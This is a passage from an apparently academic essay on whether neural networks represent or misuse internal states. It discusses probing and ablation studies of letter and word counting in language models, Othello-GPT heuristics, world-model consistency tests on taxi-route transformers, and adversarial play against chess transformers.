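### A state used on one task and ignored on another

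Suppose a language model has a state that registers whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, and uses it to choose between "is" and "are". When asked whether the subject of "The man with the children is waving" is singular or plural, the model answers "plural" because it relies on the noun nearest to the verb. Removing the information from the state disrupts the model's choice of verb but does not affect its answers to questions about grammar.

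By Harding's criteria, the state represents number for the first task but not for the second. The wrong answer to the second task is therefore neither a misrepresentation by this state nor, strictly speaking, faulty use of a representation.

Yetman argues that this view leaves out part of what a representation can explain. If someone has a map of Toronto, that should help to explain how they get from any point in the city to any other, not just from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. He proposes four conditions that are together sufficient for a state to represent a feature. The state must carry information about the feature, and the system must be able to exploit it. Exploiting this information must enable the system to behave robustly in ways related to the feature, and the state must be part of the mechanism behind that behaviour. The state in the example meets these conditions because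 of its role in choosing verbs. It therefore represents number without qualification, and we can say that the model ignores an accurate representation when it answers the question about grammar.

This is closer to how an engineer would describe the fault. But Yetman's traveller can use the map for any journey, whereas a network may be unable to use a state for some tasks. If the state forms only in the last few layers, after earlier layers have determined the answer about grammar, the model can't use it for that answer without retraining. Harding's version requires researchers to check each task separately. Under both versions, they can report that the model uses the state for verbs and that a probe can still decode it during the other task, so the dispute is partly about whether to call the state a representation in both tasks.

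Yetman also rejects the third criterion. The driver who misreads a good map shows that an accurate representation can lead to reliable failure. A map that is right about Toronto's highways and wrong about everything else will still serve a driver who stays on the highways. He concludes that accuracy alone explains neither success nor failure, and that representing need not require the possibility of misrepresentation. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also finds the criterion redundant for its own purpose of identifying beliefs.

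In the highway example, Harding's test would not detect the errors in the map's side streets, because correcting them would not improve the driver's journey. Harding can accept this, because the driver does not use the side streets for that task. But testing whether a network's whole internal model is accurate would require tasks that use all of it.

### Three levels of representation

In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) suggest that researchers need more than one concept of representation. They distinguish three levels, which suit different kinds of research, and do not claim that a higher level is more correct.

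At Level 1, a state represents anything it carries information about. Machine learning researchers commonly use "represents" this way, but this definition gives no way to identify an error. Baker and colleagues give the example of a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image, who reaches left for an object on the right. The person's visual states carry as much information about the object as they would without the glasses, so Level 1 gives no basis for calling any of them wrong.

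At Level 2, the information must also be useful for the system's goals, or be in a format the system could use. Researchers often treat information as usable if a linear probe can decode it. Misrepresentation becomes possible at this level. Suppose an electric outlet triggers the same brain activity as a face. At Level 1, the activity accurately represents "face or outlet", which is the disjunction problem again. At Level 2, if we assume the activity serves to identify people, it misrepresents the outlet as a face. But whether this counts as misrepresentation depends on the researcher's assumptions about the system's goals, and a state may meet the Level 2 requirement without affecting what the system does.

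At Level 3, a state must affect later processing or behaviour. A misrepresentation then makes the system act as if something were the case when it isn't, as when a robot's hand closes on empty air. Baker and colleagues add misuse, where the information is accurate and usable but the system acts on it wrongly. They describe the prism glasses this way at Level 3, since the information about the object's location survives but leads to the wrong reach. They call misuse another kind of misrepresentation, although it is closer to misreading a state.

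Baker and colleagues note that further training can give a state in a network a new role, so a use that departs from its old role may be correct in its new one. The disc count in the Othello example could change in this way. It would be a representation at Level 1 from the beginning, and at Level 2 for anyone who assumed the goal was to win, provided that a simple probe could decode it. It would reach Level 3 only if further training caused the later layers to read it. After that, a losing move that ignored an accurate count could be faulty use even on Millikan's theory, because it would depart from the count's normal use.

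## The view that networks often override correct internal states

A network can have an accurate internal state and still answer wrongly, whether or not the way it uses the state helps determine what the state represents. How often this happens is an empirical question, and several interpretability papers from 2026 claim that it is common in language models. According to these papers, the early and middle layers compute the right answer and the later layers override it.

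The claim has been made about many kinds of question. *CoRect* (2026) examines 500 wrong answers to prompts that conflict with what a model learned in training. In 282 of them, the right answer was the leading candidate at some layer but was later overtaken. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) describes models that register a factual error in a request but carry out the request without correcting the error, and *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports a similar gap for yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. In *RepProbe* (2026), a model counts repeated actions in a video, and a linear probe on the state that produces its answer gives the count far more accurately than the answer does.

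In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) searched activations for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite truth values. Answers read from this direction were correct 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs, and they stayed accurate when misleading prompts made one model's outputs worse. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) showed models examples with wrong labels and found that predictions read from the middle layers were often more accurate than the final ones. Switching off the later attention heads in one model, GPT-J, raised its accuracy from 37% to 48%.

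These results are not conclusive. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) argues that the method of Burns and colleagues may find a prominent feature of the text other than truth. Halawi and colleagues, like *CoRect*, used the logit lens, which applies the network's last step, scoring possible next tokens, to the residual stream at an earlier layer. The answer that scores highest at one layer out of several dozen may only be an intermediate step in the computation, and *CoRect* concedes that some of the changes it counts may be legitimate reasoning.

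*Wrong Before Right* (2026) describes the opposite revision, in which models' middle layers favor a wrong answer and their late layers switch to the right one. Copying the middle-layer states into a neutral prompt made the models produce the wrong answer, so those states did favor it. If both right and wrong answers can lead temporarily, an early lead for the right one is weak evidence that the network had settled on it.

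*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) reports that activations copied from a failed attempt at a mathematics problem into a new run were often enough to produce the right solution. Counterevidence comes from *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026), which traces a model's processing of 73 sound clips that it understood from the audio but got wrong when given only its own written caption. In most of them, the wrong idea became dominant at about the depth where right answers usually emerge, and no later layer changed it. But the captions had left out the decisive detail, so the model had little chance of forming a correct state from them.

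Counting tasks make the claim easier to test, because the right answer is a single number that researchers can vary at will.

### Counting letters

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". This is hard for a language model because it receives tokens, not letters, and must have learned how the tokens are spelled. The team tested 12 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Half were base models, and half had further training to follow instructions.

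The 10,000 prompts were split evenly among the counts 1, 2 and 3, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. The base models scored about the same as guessing, and the instruction-tuned ones reached around 40%. The base versions of Qwen and Gemma answered "1" to nearly every prompt, while Llama spread its answers almost evenly over the three numbers.

For each letter and each layer, the team trained a linear probe to predict the count. No word appeared in both the training and the test set, so a probe could not succeed by memorising words. They tried the probes in three places, with these results for Qwen2.5-3B:

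- **On single tokens**, predicting how often the letter occurs in that piece of a word, accuracy was above 90% in the early layers.
- **On the last token of the word**, predicting the count for the whole word, it was reliably above 80%.
- **On the last token of the prompt**, where the model produces its answer, it was below 80% at every layer.

Datta and colleagues conclude that the models encode the count but fail to use it. However, each probe dealt with only one letter. A probe for the letter *p* only has to read off the number of *p*'s in "apple", whereas the model must also identify from the prompt which letter to count. The probe could succeed even if the activations encoded only the spelling of "apple" and the model had not counted anything.

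Probe accuracy drops at the last token of the prompt, where the model needs the count. Even a probe trained to recover the count failed there in more than a fifth of cases. Some of the model's failure therefore seems to occur as information moves from the word to the end of the prompt, before any late layer could suppress a finished answer.

To find what goes wrong in the late layers, the team applied the logit lens to about 100 wrong answers per model and measured a gap:

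gap = *P*(answer given) − *P*(right answer).

In Qwen2.5-3B, the attention heads in the last layer widened the gap by about 9 percentage points. The MLP in that layer added 8 points, and the preceding MLP added 4. In Llama-3.2-3B, nearly all of the late widening came from the last MLP, which added 7.5 points. Datta and colleagues call such components "negative circuits" and say they suppress the right answer.

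However, the gap can widen without any suppression. Suppose the right answer is 3, and just before the last layer the model gives "1" a probability of 30% and "3" a probability of 5%. If the last layer raises these to 65% and 10%, the gap grows from 25 to 55 percentage points, even though the right answer has become twice as likely. Choosing prompts that the model answers wrongly adds to the problem, because its answer is then more probable than the right one by definition, so some layer must have opened a gap. A model that answered "1" by default, with no count anywhere in its activations, would show the same pattern.

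The team's other test was activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. They paired a prompt such as "The number of a's in apple is" with a corrupted version that has a different answer, such as "The number of a's in ada is". They then ran the corrupted prompt with one component's activations copied from the original, and measured how far the output moved back:

restoration = (Δ<sub>patched</sub> − Δ<sub>corrupted</sub>) / (Δ<sub>original</sub> − Δ<sub>corrupted</sub>).

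Here Δ is the score of the correct count for the original prompt minus the average score of the two highest-scoring alternatives. A restoration of 1 means the copied activations fully restored the original preference, and a negative value means they pushed the output further from it.

Datta and colleagues found no attention head that specialised in carrying letter information to the end of the prompt. One late head in Qwen2.5-3B had a restoration of about −10% to −15%, which they count as further evidence of suppression.

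The patching experiments used only pairs in which Δ<sub>original</sub> was above zero, meaning the model already favoured the right count over the average of the rival counts. The results therefore provide little information about the model's clearest failures. Since Qwen nearly always answered "1", the right answer was probably 1 for most of the prompts that passed this filter.

The averaging can also make an effect look more consistent than it is, because the team weighted each score by its own size. A component that scored −15% in one case and zero in nine others would get an average of −15%, whereas an ordinary mean would be −1.5%. Datta and colleagues also place the late head in layer 32, which they call the last, but the other counting study reports that this model has 36 layers. The head may therefore not be in the layer identified with the logit lens.

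### Counting repeated words

A more direct test is to remove the suspect component and see whether the model then gives the right answer. Sohan Venkatesh did this in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*. He asked five instruction-tuned models to count the word "apple" in a list of ten apples separated by spaces. Three failed, always with the same wrong number. Using the logit lens, he traced each wrong number to an MLP block late in the network.

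| Model | Answer for ten apples | MLP that writes the wrong answer | Probe *R*² at that layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | layer 14 of 16 | 0.997 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14 | layers 22 and 26 of 28 | 0.98 and 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8 | layer 24 of 28 | 0.977 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10 | none | |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | none | |

Venkatesh trained the probes on lists of 3 to 15 apples. *R*² is the share of the variation in the true count that the probe's predictions account for. At these lengths, an *R*² of 0.99 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.4 words, and an *R*² of 0.95 to about 0.8. In Llama-3.2-1B, *R*² was above 0.99 from the first layer onward.

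The wrong answers depended on the format of the list. In Llama-3.2-3B, putting commas, line breaks or vertical bars between the words restored the right answer, and the layer-26 MLP then pushed the output towards 10 and away from 14. None of these changes helped Llama-3.2-1B. The paper is inconsistent about Qwen2.5-1.5B. Its results table shows that commas restored the right answer, but a later section reports that no delimiter did.

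The answer also depended on what was repeated. Llama-3.2-1B answered "8" for ten copies of "apple", "cat", "the", "a" or "X", but correctly counted ten copies of the digit 1 or 0. For ten copies of the digit 7 it answered "9". Venkatesh suggests that the model has learned to associate lists of repeated words with a particular number. He concludes that the models represent the count correctly, and that a late MLP overwrites it when the format triggers this association.

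### What happens without the late MLP

If a late block overwrites a correct count, removing the block should let the count reach the output. Venkatesh set the output of the layer-14 MLP in Llama-3.2-1B to zero. He did the same to the layer-26 MLP in Llama-3.2-3B. In a second test on that MLP, he replaced its output with its average over lists of distinct words.

| Apples in the list | Llama-3.2-1B, intact | Llama-3.2-1B, layer 14 zeroed | Llama-3.2-3B, layer 26 zeroed | Llama-3.2-3B, layer 26 averaged |
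|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 14 |

In the smaller model, removing the block never produced a 10, or the right count for a list of any other length. The intact model counted eight apples correctly, and removing the block made its answer wrong. The block clearly affects the answer, but these results don't suggest that it overrides a correct count. Venkatesh explains them by saying that other parts of the network also contribute to the wrong answer. That may be true, but the probe is then the main evidence that this model has the right count at all.

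The logit lens does not show the count there either. Just before layer 14, the leading number was "12" for every list length he tested from 7 to 15. For the ten-apple list, the block therefore replaced one wrong number with another. "10" was among the top five candidates at that point, but it might also have been there if the model were guessing at a plausible length.

Venkatesh takes the constant "12" to mean that the block receives the same input however long the list is. If the probe results are correct, this can't be quite right, because a probe can only recover the count from activations that change with it. Only the leading number stays the same. The probe must be using information that the network's last step does not turn into a number at that layer.

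A probe that predicts the count may be detecting the length of the list. When every word is "apple", the count and the length are equal, and each extra apple moves the end of the prompt by one position, so a probe could predict the count from position alone. Llama and Qwen use an encoding that gives their attention heads only the distances between tokens, but *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) reports that models with this encoding still carry information about absolute position. One reason is that each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the number of earlier tokens affects the output of attention. This position information would be present whether or not the model was counting apples.

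This explanation fits two details of the results. In Llama-3.2-1B, the probe was at chance level on the initial token encodings and almost perfect after the first layer, as expected if it were detecting position. The probe was also more accurate for repeated words than for distinct ones, which Venkatesh sees as evidence that the model encodes the count especially well where it fails. But lists of apples differ only in length, while lists of distinct words also differ in their words, which makes the count harder to decode.

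Telling count and length apart would require probing lists in which they differ. Venkatesh used such lists, with nine apples and one banana, but did not train probes on them. All five models miscounted the apples when spaces separated the words. Qwen2.5-3B answered "10", the length of the list. He argues that this model detected the banana, which received two to four times as much attention as an apple in 10 of the 36 layers, but failed to use the information. The model may instead have had an accurate state for the length and misread it as the number of apples. It does not always confuse the two, though, since it answered "0" for a list of ten bananas.

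If the probe detects only length in Llama-3.2-1B as well, the model may never have formed a count of the apples. The error would then come from a missing or wrong internal state, so the override account would not apply.

The larger Llama model supports Venkatesh's conclusion much better. The intact model answered "14" for lists of 10, 11 and 12 apples. Both ways of disabling the layer-26 MLP shifted the scores towards the right answer at every length. When the MLP's output was replaced with an average, the model was right for 8, 9 and 11 apples and off by one for 10, 12 and 15. The average was the same for every list, so it cannot explain why the answers rose with the number of apples. Some other part of the network must have carried information about the number, which reached the output once the MLP's usual contribution was removed.

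This is the best evidence in either counting study for an outweighed state. The length problem barely weakens it, because the length of a list of identical words is the right answer. But the state seems to have been only roughly correct. The probe at that layer had a typical error of 0.8 words, so answers that miss by one are about what we would expect from it. When Venkatesh reworded the question, the same model correctly answered "10" even though the layer-26 block still favoured "14", which suggests that either signal can outweigh the other. He analysed only one prompt per condition, so it is hard to know how general this is.

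The two Qwen models that counted correctly give another reason to be cautious about probes. The probe's *R*² fell to 0.86 and 0.84 in their last layer, lower than in the Llama models that failed. An *R*² of 0.86 means a typical error of about 1.4 words, so the probe was less accurate than the model's own answers.

### Larger and newer models

Both studies used models with at most 9 billion parameters, and Datta and colleagues found no improvement from their smaller models to their larger ones. Newer models of similar size do better on at least some counting tasks. *The Position Curse* (2026) reports that, for sequences of up to 20 items, the Qwen3.5 model with 2 billion parameters gave the right length 78% of the time, the 4-billion model 96% and the 9-billion model 100%. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) notes that by November 2025 the leading chat models could count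 the *r*'s in "strawberry" but still made mistakes with misspelled or invented words. The paper also gives evidence that developers had trained models on the strawberry question itself.

*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) tested 205 models on much longer lists of identical items. Each model had a fairly sharp limit beyond which it usually miscounted. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5, a recent Anthropic model, counted correctly up to 317 items, apart from a few slips. Some errors past the limit had a clear structure. In 32 of 47 cases, Gemini 3.7 Flash gave a number exactly 100 too low, so it had apparently kept most of the count. But these are closed models, and their answers alone can't show where the hundred was lost.

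Dai and Fan probed six open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. Below each model's limit, a linear probe recovered the exact count 69% to 96% of the time in the early layers and less often in the last layer. Past the limit, they could not recover the exact count from any layer they probed. In the early layers, the probe's prediction still rose with the number of items, but in most models only 0.3 to 0.5 times as fast as below the limit. In the last layer, it fell as the number of items rose. They had fitted the probes below the limit, so probes trained on longer lists might do better. Still, these models seem to err when their internal count has become unreliable, which is closer to misrepresentation than to an override.

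Editing the probed direction at the last token almost never changed the answer, even below the limit. Copying the whole final-layer state from another prompt did carry over the first token of that prompt's answer, even when Dai and Fan reset the probed direction to its old value. The probe had therefore found a correlate of the count that the output did not depend on at the last token. Edits across the list items in the middle layers worked better, changing the answer in three of the six models. *Understanding Counting Mechanisms* (2026) also reports count states that keep their effect when researchers move them from one context to another. Networks therefore use some of the counts that probes can decode, though not necessarily everywhere a probe can decode them.

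*Count Me If You Can* suggests why a trained probe may succeed where the model fails. In two models with about 30 billion parameters, the states for neighbouring large counts were three to six times closer together than those for neighbouring small counts. A probe trained to tell these states apart can use small differences that the model's last step may miss. Suppressing some late MLP blocks improved the answers for large counts, as it did in Llama-3.2-3B.

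This remedy does not work for every model. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) gave seven models with 14 to 72 billion parameters the same lists of 3 to 15 items. When a model answered wrongly, a linear probe on its last layer still recovered the right count 85% to 96% of the time, compared with about 7% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. A probe trained to predict the number the model was about to give was right only 40% to 76% of the time, although the model produces that number from the same state. How easily a linear probe reads a number is evidently a poor guide to how much that number affects the output.

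The models also failed in different ways. Qwen 2.5 32B was right every time for lists of ten items but only 5% of the time for lists of eleven, because it tended to give even numbers in place of odd ones. Gemma 2 27B often did the same, while Llama 3.1 70B usually gave a number that was too low.

Ait Hou and colleagues then reversed the output of a late MLP and halved its strength. This corrected 20% to 25% of the odd-number errors in two Qwen models, but only 5.5% of those in Gemma. In Qwen, it corrected 84 answers but made 182 correct ones wrong. When they varied the MLP's strength, accuracy on even numbers rose from 75.5% to 86.5%, while accuracy on odd numbers fell from 65.3% to 58.1%. The MLP that seemed to override the correct count in some lists therefore helped produce it in others.

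## The view that networks run on many heuristics and have no single model to misuse

A late MLP that corrects some counts and spoils others may be applying a collection of heuristics rather than overriding anything. The answer may be the combined output of those heuristics. If so, the network may have no internal model that could be wrong or misused.

A sceptic can argue that even when a probe decodes an Othello board from a network's activations, the network may have no single model of the board to misuse. The probe takes a weighted sum of activations that many separate heuristics have produced, so the board may be the researcher's summary of those heuristics. Similarly, suppose a thousand people guess the number of sweets in a jar, and the average of their guesses is almost exactly right. Each then bets on their own guess, and most of them lose. It makes no sense to ask whether the crowd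 misused its accurate estimate, because nobody in the crowd had that estimate.

The comparison fails if someone works out the average and announces it before the betting starts. The bettors then share an estimate, which may be wrong, or which they may ignore or misread. The sceptic's case therefore depends on whether the network's heuristics jointly produce a representation of the board that later layers use, or each affect the choice of move separately.

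### Rules that build the board

In 2024, a group of interpretability researchers investigated how Othello-GPT works out the board from a list of moves, and the legal moves from the board. Their best guess was that it uses a "bag of heuristics", meaning many independent rules that each deal with a small part of the board. They could not rule out that the network had also learned a single compact algorithm.

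A neuron in the second layer implements one of these rules. If a player has just placed a disc on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes the internal board towards "theirs" (belonging to the player who has just moved) for B4, C4 and D4. The rule needs no condition for D4 because it is one of the four squares that hold discs from the start.

Suppose White has just played A4. The rule gives the right result on some boards and the wrong result on others:

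| B4, C4 and D4 before the move | Correct colours after the move | Colours the rule favours |
|---|---|---|
| black, black, white | white, white, white | white, white, white |
| white, black, black | white, black, black | white, white, white |

On the first board, White traps the discs on B4 and C4, which turn white. On the second, White traps nothing in this row, so A4 must have been legal because it trapped discs along another line. The rule still fires because it checks only whether B4 and C4 are occupied, and it pushes C4 and D4 towards the wrong colour.

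The researchers found that the network usually recovers from such mistakes, though it needs more layers to do so. The decoded content of a square often changed back and forth in the early layers, as expected if many fallible rules were contributing to it. A network like this relies on correct rules constantly outweighing mistaken ones to get the right answer.

The A4 rule also does not carry over to other parts of the board, where Othello-GPT needs other neurons for the same pattern. A person who understands how discs get trapped can apply the same rule to every line.

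The design of a transformer helps to explain this. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it can't replay up to 60 moves one at a time. It also can't simply update the board it computed for the previous move, because that board exists only in the later layers, and the early layers at the next position have access only to what early layers produced at previous positions. The network therefore has to compute many squares at once from partial information.

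Local rules are therefore weaker evidence against a systematic method than they may seem. A circuit that adds two numbers correctly also consists of simple parts, each of which responds to a few digits and none of which does addition by itself.

### Rules that choose the moves

The same researchers looked for neurons that detect when a move is legal. Othello has 1,036 patterns that can make a move legal, such as an empty square followed by an opposing disc and then one of the player's own. They found 610 neurons that each detected a group of these patterns with very few misses or false alarms. Other neurons responded mainly to the move number, which helps predict legal moves because corners and edges are more often legal late in the game, but carries no direct information about the colours of the discs on the board.

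When the team switched off pattern neurons in the fourth to seventh layers, the probability of the corresponding move fell by 1.5% on average. Switching them off in the last layer raised it by 15%. According to the team, the last layer lowers scores that are too high, because the training games were random and the best prediction therefore gives every legal move the same probability. A late layer that lowers the score of a correct answer may therefore be improving the prediction.

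Singh and colleagues automated the search for such rules. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that predicts how strongly the neuron responds. The questions were about the content of each square, the last move and which discs had just changed colour. Trees with at most four questions in a row explained more than 70% of the variation in the responses of 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the sixth layer.

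One rule of this kind applies when C0 is empty, D1 is "theirs" and E2 is "mine" (the numbering starts at zero). The three squares lie on a diagonal, so if Black is to move, a black disc on C0 would trap the white disc on D1. The rule does not cover a board where D1 and E2 are both white and the next square, F3, is black. C0 is legal there too, but the network needs another rule to detect that.

Singh and colleagues tested the neurons by switching off those that responded to one pattern for a given square. For squares outside the central 16, the probability of the move fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of the positions where that pattern made the move legal, but in only 8% of those where a different pattern did. The neurons thus do roughly what their rules describe, but because the effect was incomplete, the team concluded that they had missed other mechanisms.

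Two of their other results fit a network in which early heuristics compute a shared representation of the board and later heuristics use it. The trees worked about as well when their inputs came from the board decoded from the network as when they came from the true board. The team could also tell which squares a neuron responds to by comparing its input weights with the directions that a board probe uses.

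### Different routes to the same place

A network with a single model of its subject should behave consistently, regardless of how its neurons are organized. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested for this consistency using only the networks' outputs.

They first showed why a high rate of legal moves proves little. In their variant of Connect Four, two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column has room for 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board will still make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

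Their own tests compare longer continuations. If two sequences of moves lead to the same state, a model should allow the same continuations after both, which they call compression. If the sequences lead to different states, the model should allow some continuations after one that it rules out after the other, which they call distinction. A continuation counts as allowed if the model gives every step in it a probability above 1%.

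Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each sequence began with an origin and a destination, followed by directions such as "north" or "east". One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and a third from random routes. The team also tested the two versions of Othello-GPT.

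| Network | Compression | Distinction: share of the model's differences that are real | Distinction: share of real differences the model makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Taxi, routes with traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Taxi, random routes | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Othello, synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

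All three taxi networks predicted a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time. In the random-route network, a linear probe identified the current intersection 99% of the time. Yet for half the states, the continuations that network allowed differed depending on which of two routes had led there.

Someone who trusts the probe could say that this network represents its location correctly but that the earlier route interferes with its choice of turn, which would be faulty use. A sceptic could say that the network has no single state for being at that intersection, and that the probe gives the same label to states that the network processes differently. The test can't show which is right because it measures only outputs. It is also strict, since a pair of routes fails if just one of 30 sampled continuations is allowed after one route but not the other.

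Vafa and colleagues tested one version of the faulty-use explanation. They reconstructed the street map implied by the random-route network's directions, and it contained streets that ran in impossible directions or would have needed flyovers. They then took correct routes and added random mistakes at the network's own error rate. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real Manhattan, so the network was not simply following an accurate map with occasional random mistakes. It might still have had an accurate map that it systematically misread, for instance by mishandling one kind of junction.

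When the researchers replaced 1% of the shortest-route network's turns with other legal turns, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to about two-thirds. When they replaced 10%, fewer than one in ten routes were valid. The random-route network's share barely fell at either rate.

The Othello results are a strong reply to the sceptic because they indicate that a large set of heuristics can behave very much like a single model of the board. Synthetic Othello-GPT, the kind of network in which researchers had found many local rules, passed both tests almost perfectly. It also completed 97% of games legally when random legal moves replaced 10% of its own.

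The championship version completed only 5% of its games legally under the same conditions. Its compression score of zero is less damaging than it looks, because players who reach the same board through different openings may differ in skill or style, and a network that predicts human moves could reasonably predict different replies from them. Those differences do not explain why the network started making illegal moves after a few unexpected moves.

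Researchers can run the same tests on general language models, though with less access to the models' probabilities. In 2024, GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle in a set about seating three people. But its compression score was only 0.21, because it often accepted a further clue after one set of statements but rejected the same clue after an equivalent set.

### What a network extrapolates

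In 2025, Vafa and colleagues asked instead what a network assumes when it learns a new task from a few examples. For Othello, they gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned the network on a small number of labelled games, and looked at its predictions for other games. They repeated this with many sets of labels and measured two things:

respect for state = *P*(same prediction | same board)

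distinction between states = *P*(different predictions | different boards).

If a network organises its knowledge by board position, a label it learns from one game should carry over to every game that reaches the same position. Testing this showed that Othello networks tend to group boards by their legal next moves.

The clearest support for this view comes from a transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained on simulated orbits. It predicted the positions of planets accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. But when they fine-tuned it to predict the force of gravity on a planet, its predictions were poor, and the law of gravity that best described them differed between groups of solar systems. If the network uses a different rule for each group, it has no single law of gravity that we could call wrong or misapplied.

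But fine-tuning changes a network, and it may favour whatever information is easiest to connect to the new output. Othello-GPT could use a board in its middle layers to find legal moves, yet learn to predict new labels from its list of legal moves because that list is closer to the output. The test would then show that the network does not use the board by default for new tasks, but it would not show whether the network uses the board for the original task. Vafa and colleagues care about new tasks because people use foundation models for them.

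### Attacks on chess models

Balogh and Jelasity (2026) tested more directly whether a decoded board matters in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*. They trained 24 chess transformers with 86 million parameters each, using six sets of games and four training methods. Three of the sets contained random games, and the other three contained games played by people or chess engines. Models trained on the largest sets made legal moves at least 99.7% of the time in ordinary games.

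An opponent then played White against each model, making only legal moves while trying to get the model to make an illegal one. In one attack, White chose the move that led the model to give the highest probability to an illegal reply. In another, White chose the move that caused the largest error in the board decoded by a linear probe. If illegal moves result from a wrong internal board, the second attack should work well.

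The results below are for a model trained with standard next-token prediction on 10 million random games. The first column of results includes cases where the model wrongly predicted the end of the game.

| How White chose its moves | Attack succeeded | Illegal moves only |
|---|---|---|
| To make an illegal reply more likely | 97.2% | 44.5% |
| To make the decoded board less accurate | 54.1% | 13.4% |
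| The legal move the model least expected | 51.6% | 25.6% |
| At random | 67.3% | 9.3% |

The attack on the decoded board did worse than random play overall. From this and other evidence, Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the decoded boards have no causal role in most of the models' predictions.

If we count only illegal moves, however, the attack on the decoded board did better than random play, both for this model and for 10 of the other 11 models trained on random games. But this may be an effect of unfamiliar positions, since moves that the model did not expect worked even better. The breakdown is also incomplete, because for random play, illegal moves and wrong endings together account for only 25.7% of games, while the total is 67.3%.

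The most successful attack also had an advantage because it searched directly for illegal moves, which are what the test counts. So it would do well whether those moves came from a wrong internal board, a bad rule or a competing heuristic. The attack on the decoded board instead maximised the error over all 64 squares, many of which don't affect the next move.

A better test is whether an illegal move would have been legal on the decoded board. If so, the model may have reasoned correctly from a wrong board. For the model in the table, this was true of only 14% of the illegal moves that the attack on the decoded board produced, compared with 39% for the equivalent model trained on 500,000 random games. The paper's text and the table's caption define this measure in opposite ways, but only the caption's definition fits the conclusion that the probe was usually not the cause of the illegal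 moves.

Balogh and Jelasity also trained half of the models to report the board while learning to predict moves. With the larger sets of games, the board decoded from these models was almost perfect, but the models were no harder to attack. For models given next-token training on 10 million random games, the most successful attack worked 97.6% of the time with the extra training and 97.2% without it. An accurate board in the last layer is evidently not enough to prevent illegal moves.

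Models trained on games between people seemed more reliable at first. The best attack succeeded against one of them only about 39% of the time from familiar openings, but 86% of the time after 60 random legal moves. Many models also failed suddenly after 150 moves, the length of the longest games in training. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the models do not use an abstract board. However, some models with a different positional encoding kept playing legally past that point, so the failures may partly come from how the models track move numbers.

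### What an illegal move reveals

Balogh and Jelasity sorted the errors into seven types. They argue that only two clearly point to a wrong board, namely moving a piece from an empty square and moving a piece that belongs to the opponent. The others could have several causes:

- **The piece can't move.** The model may have missed a piece that blocks it, or it may have ignored the rule that a player must get out of check.
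- **The piece moves in the wrong direction.** If a bishop moves along a row, the model may have mistaken it for a rook, or it may have the wrong rule for bishops.
- **The move breaks another rule.** An illegal attempt to castle may come from a wrong board, a wrong rule or a wrong record of earlier moves.
- **The game ends at the wrong time.** The model may have misplaced a piece, or it may have failed to recognise checkmate.
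- **The output is not a move.** The model has produced something that does not follow the chess notation.

The most common errors always included choosing a piece that could not move and errors in the mixed category that includes castling. Most of the models' failures therefore can't be classified from the move alone.

Even the two supposedly clear types leave some doubt. Black often moves a knight from g8 to f6 early in the game. A model might have a strong tendency to predict this move, and that tendency might outweigh its internal board. The model would then predict the move after the knight has left, even though the board correctly shows g8 as empty.

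In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) sorted illegal moves in Othello in a similar way, into moves to occupied squares, moves that trap nothing and moves out of turn. Linear probes on the sixth layer of Othello-GPT distinguished these from legal moves and from one another. The probability that the network assigned to illegal moves rose during the game, reaching 7.1% at the 58th move. Heuristics that work badly in rare late positions would produce this rise, but so would a single model of the board that gradually became less accurate. Cao and colleagues did not test whether any of the decoded information affects the network's moves.

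### Whether the heuristics share a board

The chess results give the sceptic limited support because Balogh and Jelasity read the board from the last layer, after which the network only scores the tokens. If earlier layers had used a board to choose the move, the probe could have found a remnant of it that no longer affected anything.

This also weakens their evidence from gradients. They calculated which direction of change in the last layer's state would most affect the probe's error and which would most affect the error in predicting the next move. The two directions were nearly at right angles in every model, so they concluded that the two tasks rely on separate parts of the state. But we would expect the same result if the network had already turned its board into scores for moves by the last layer.

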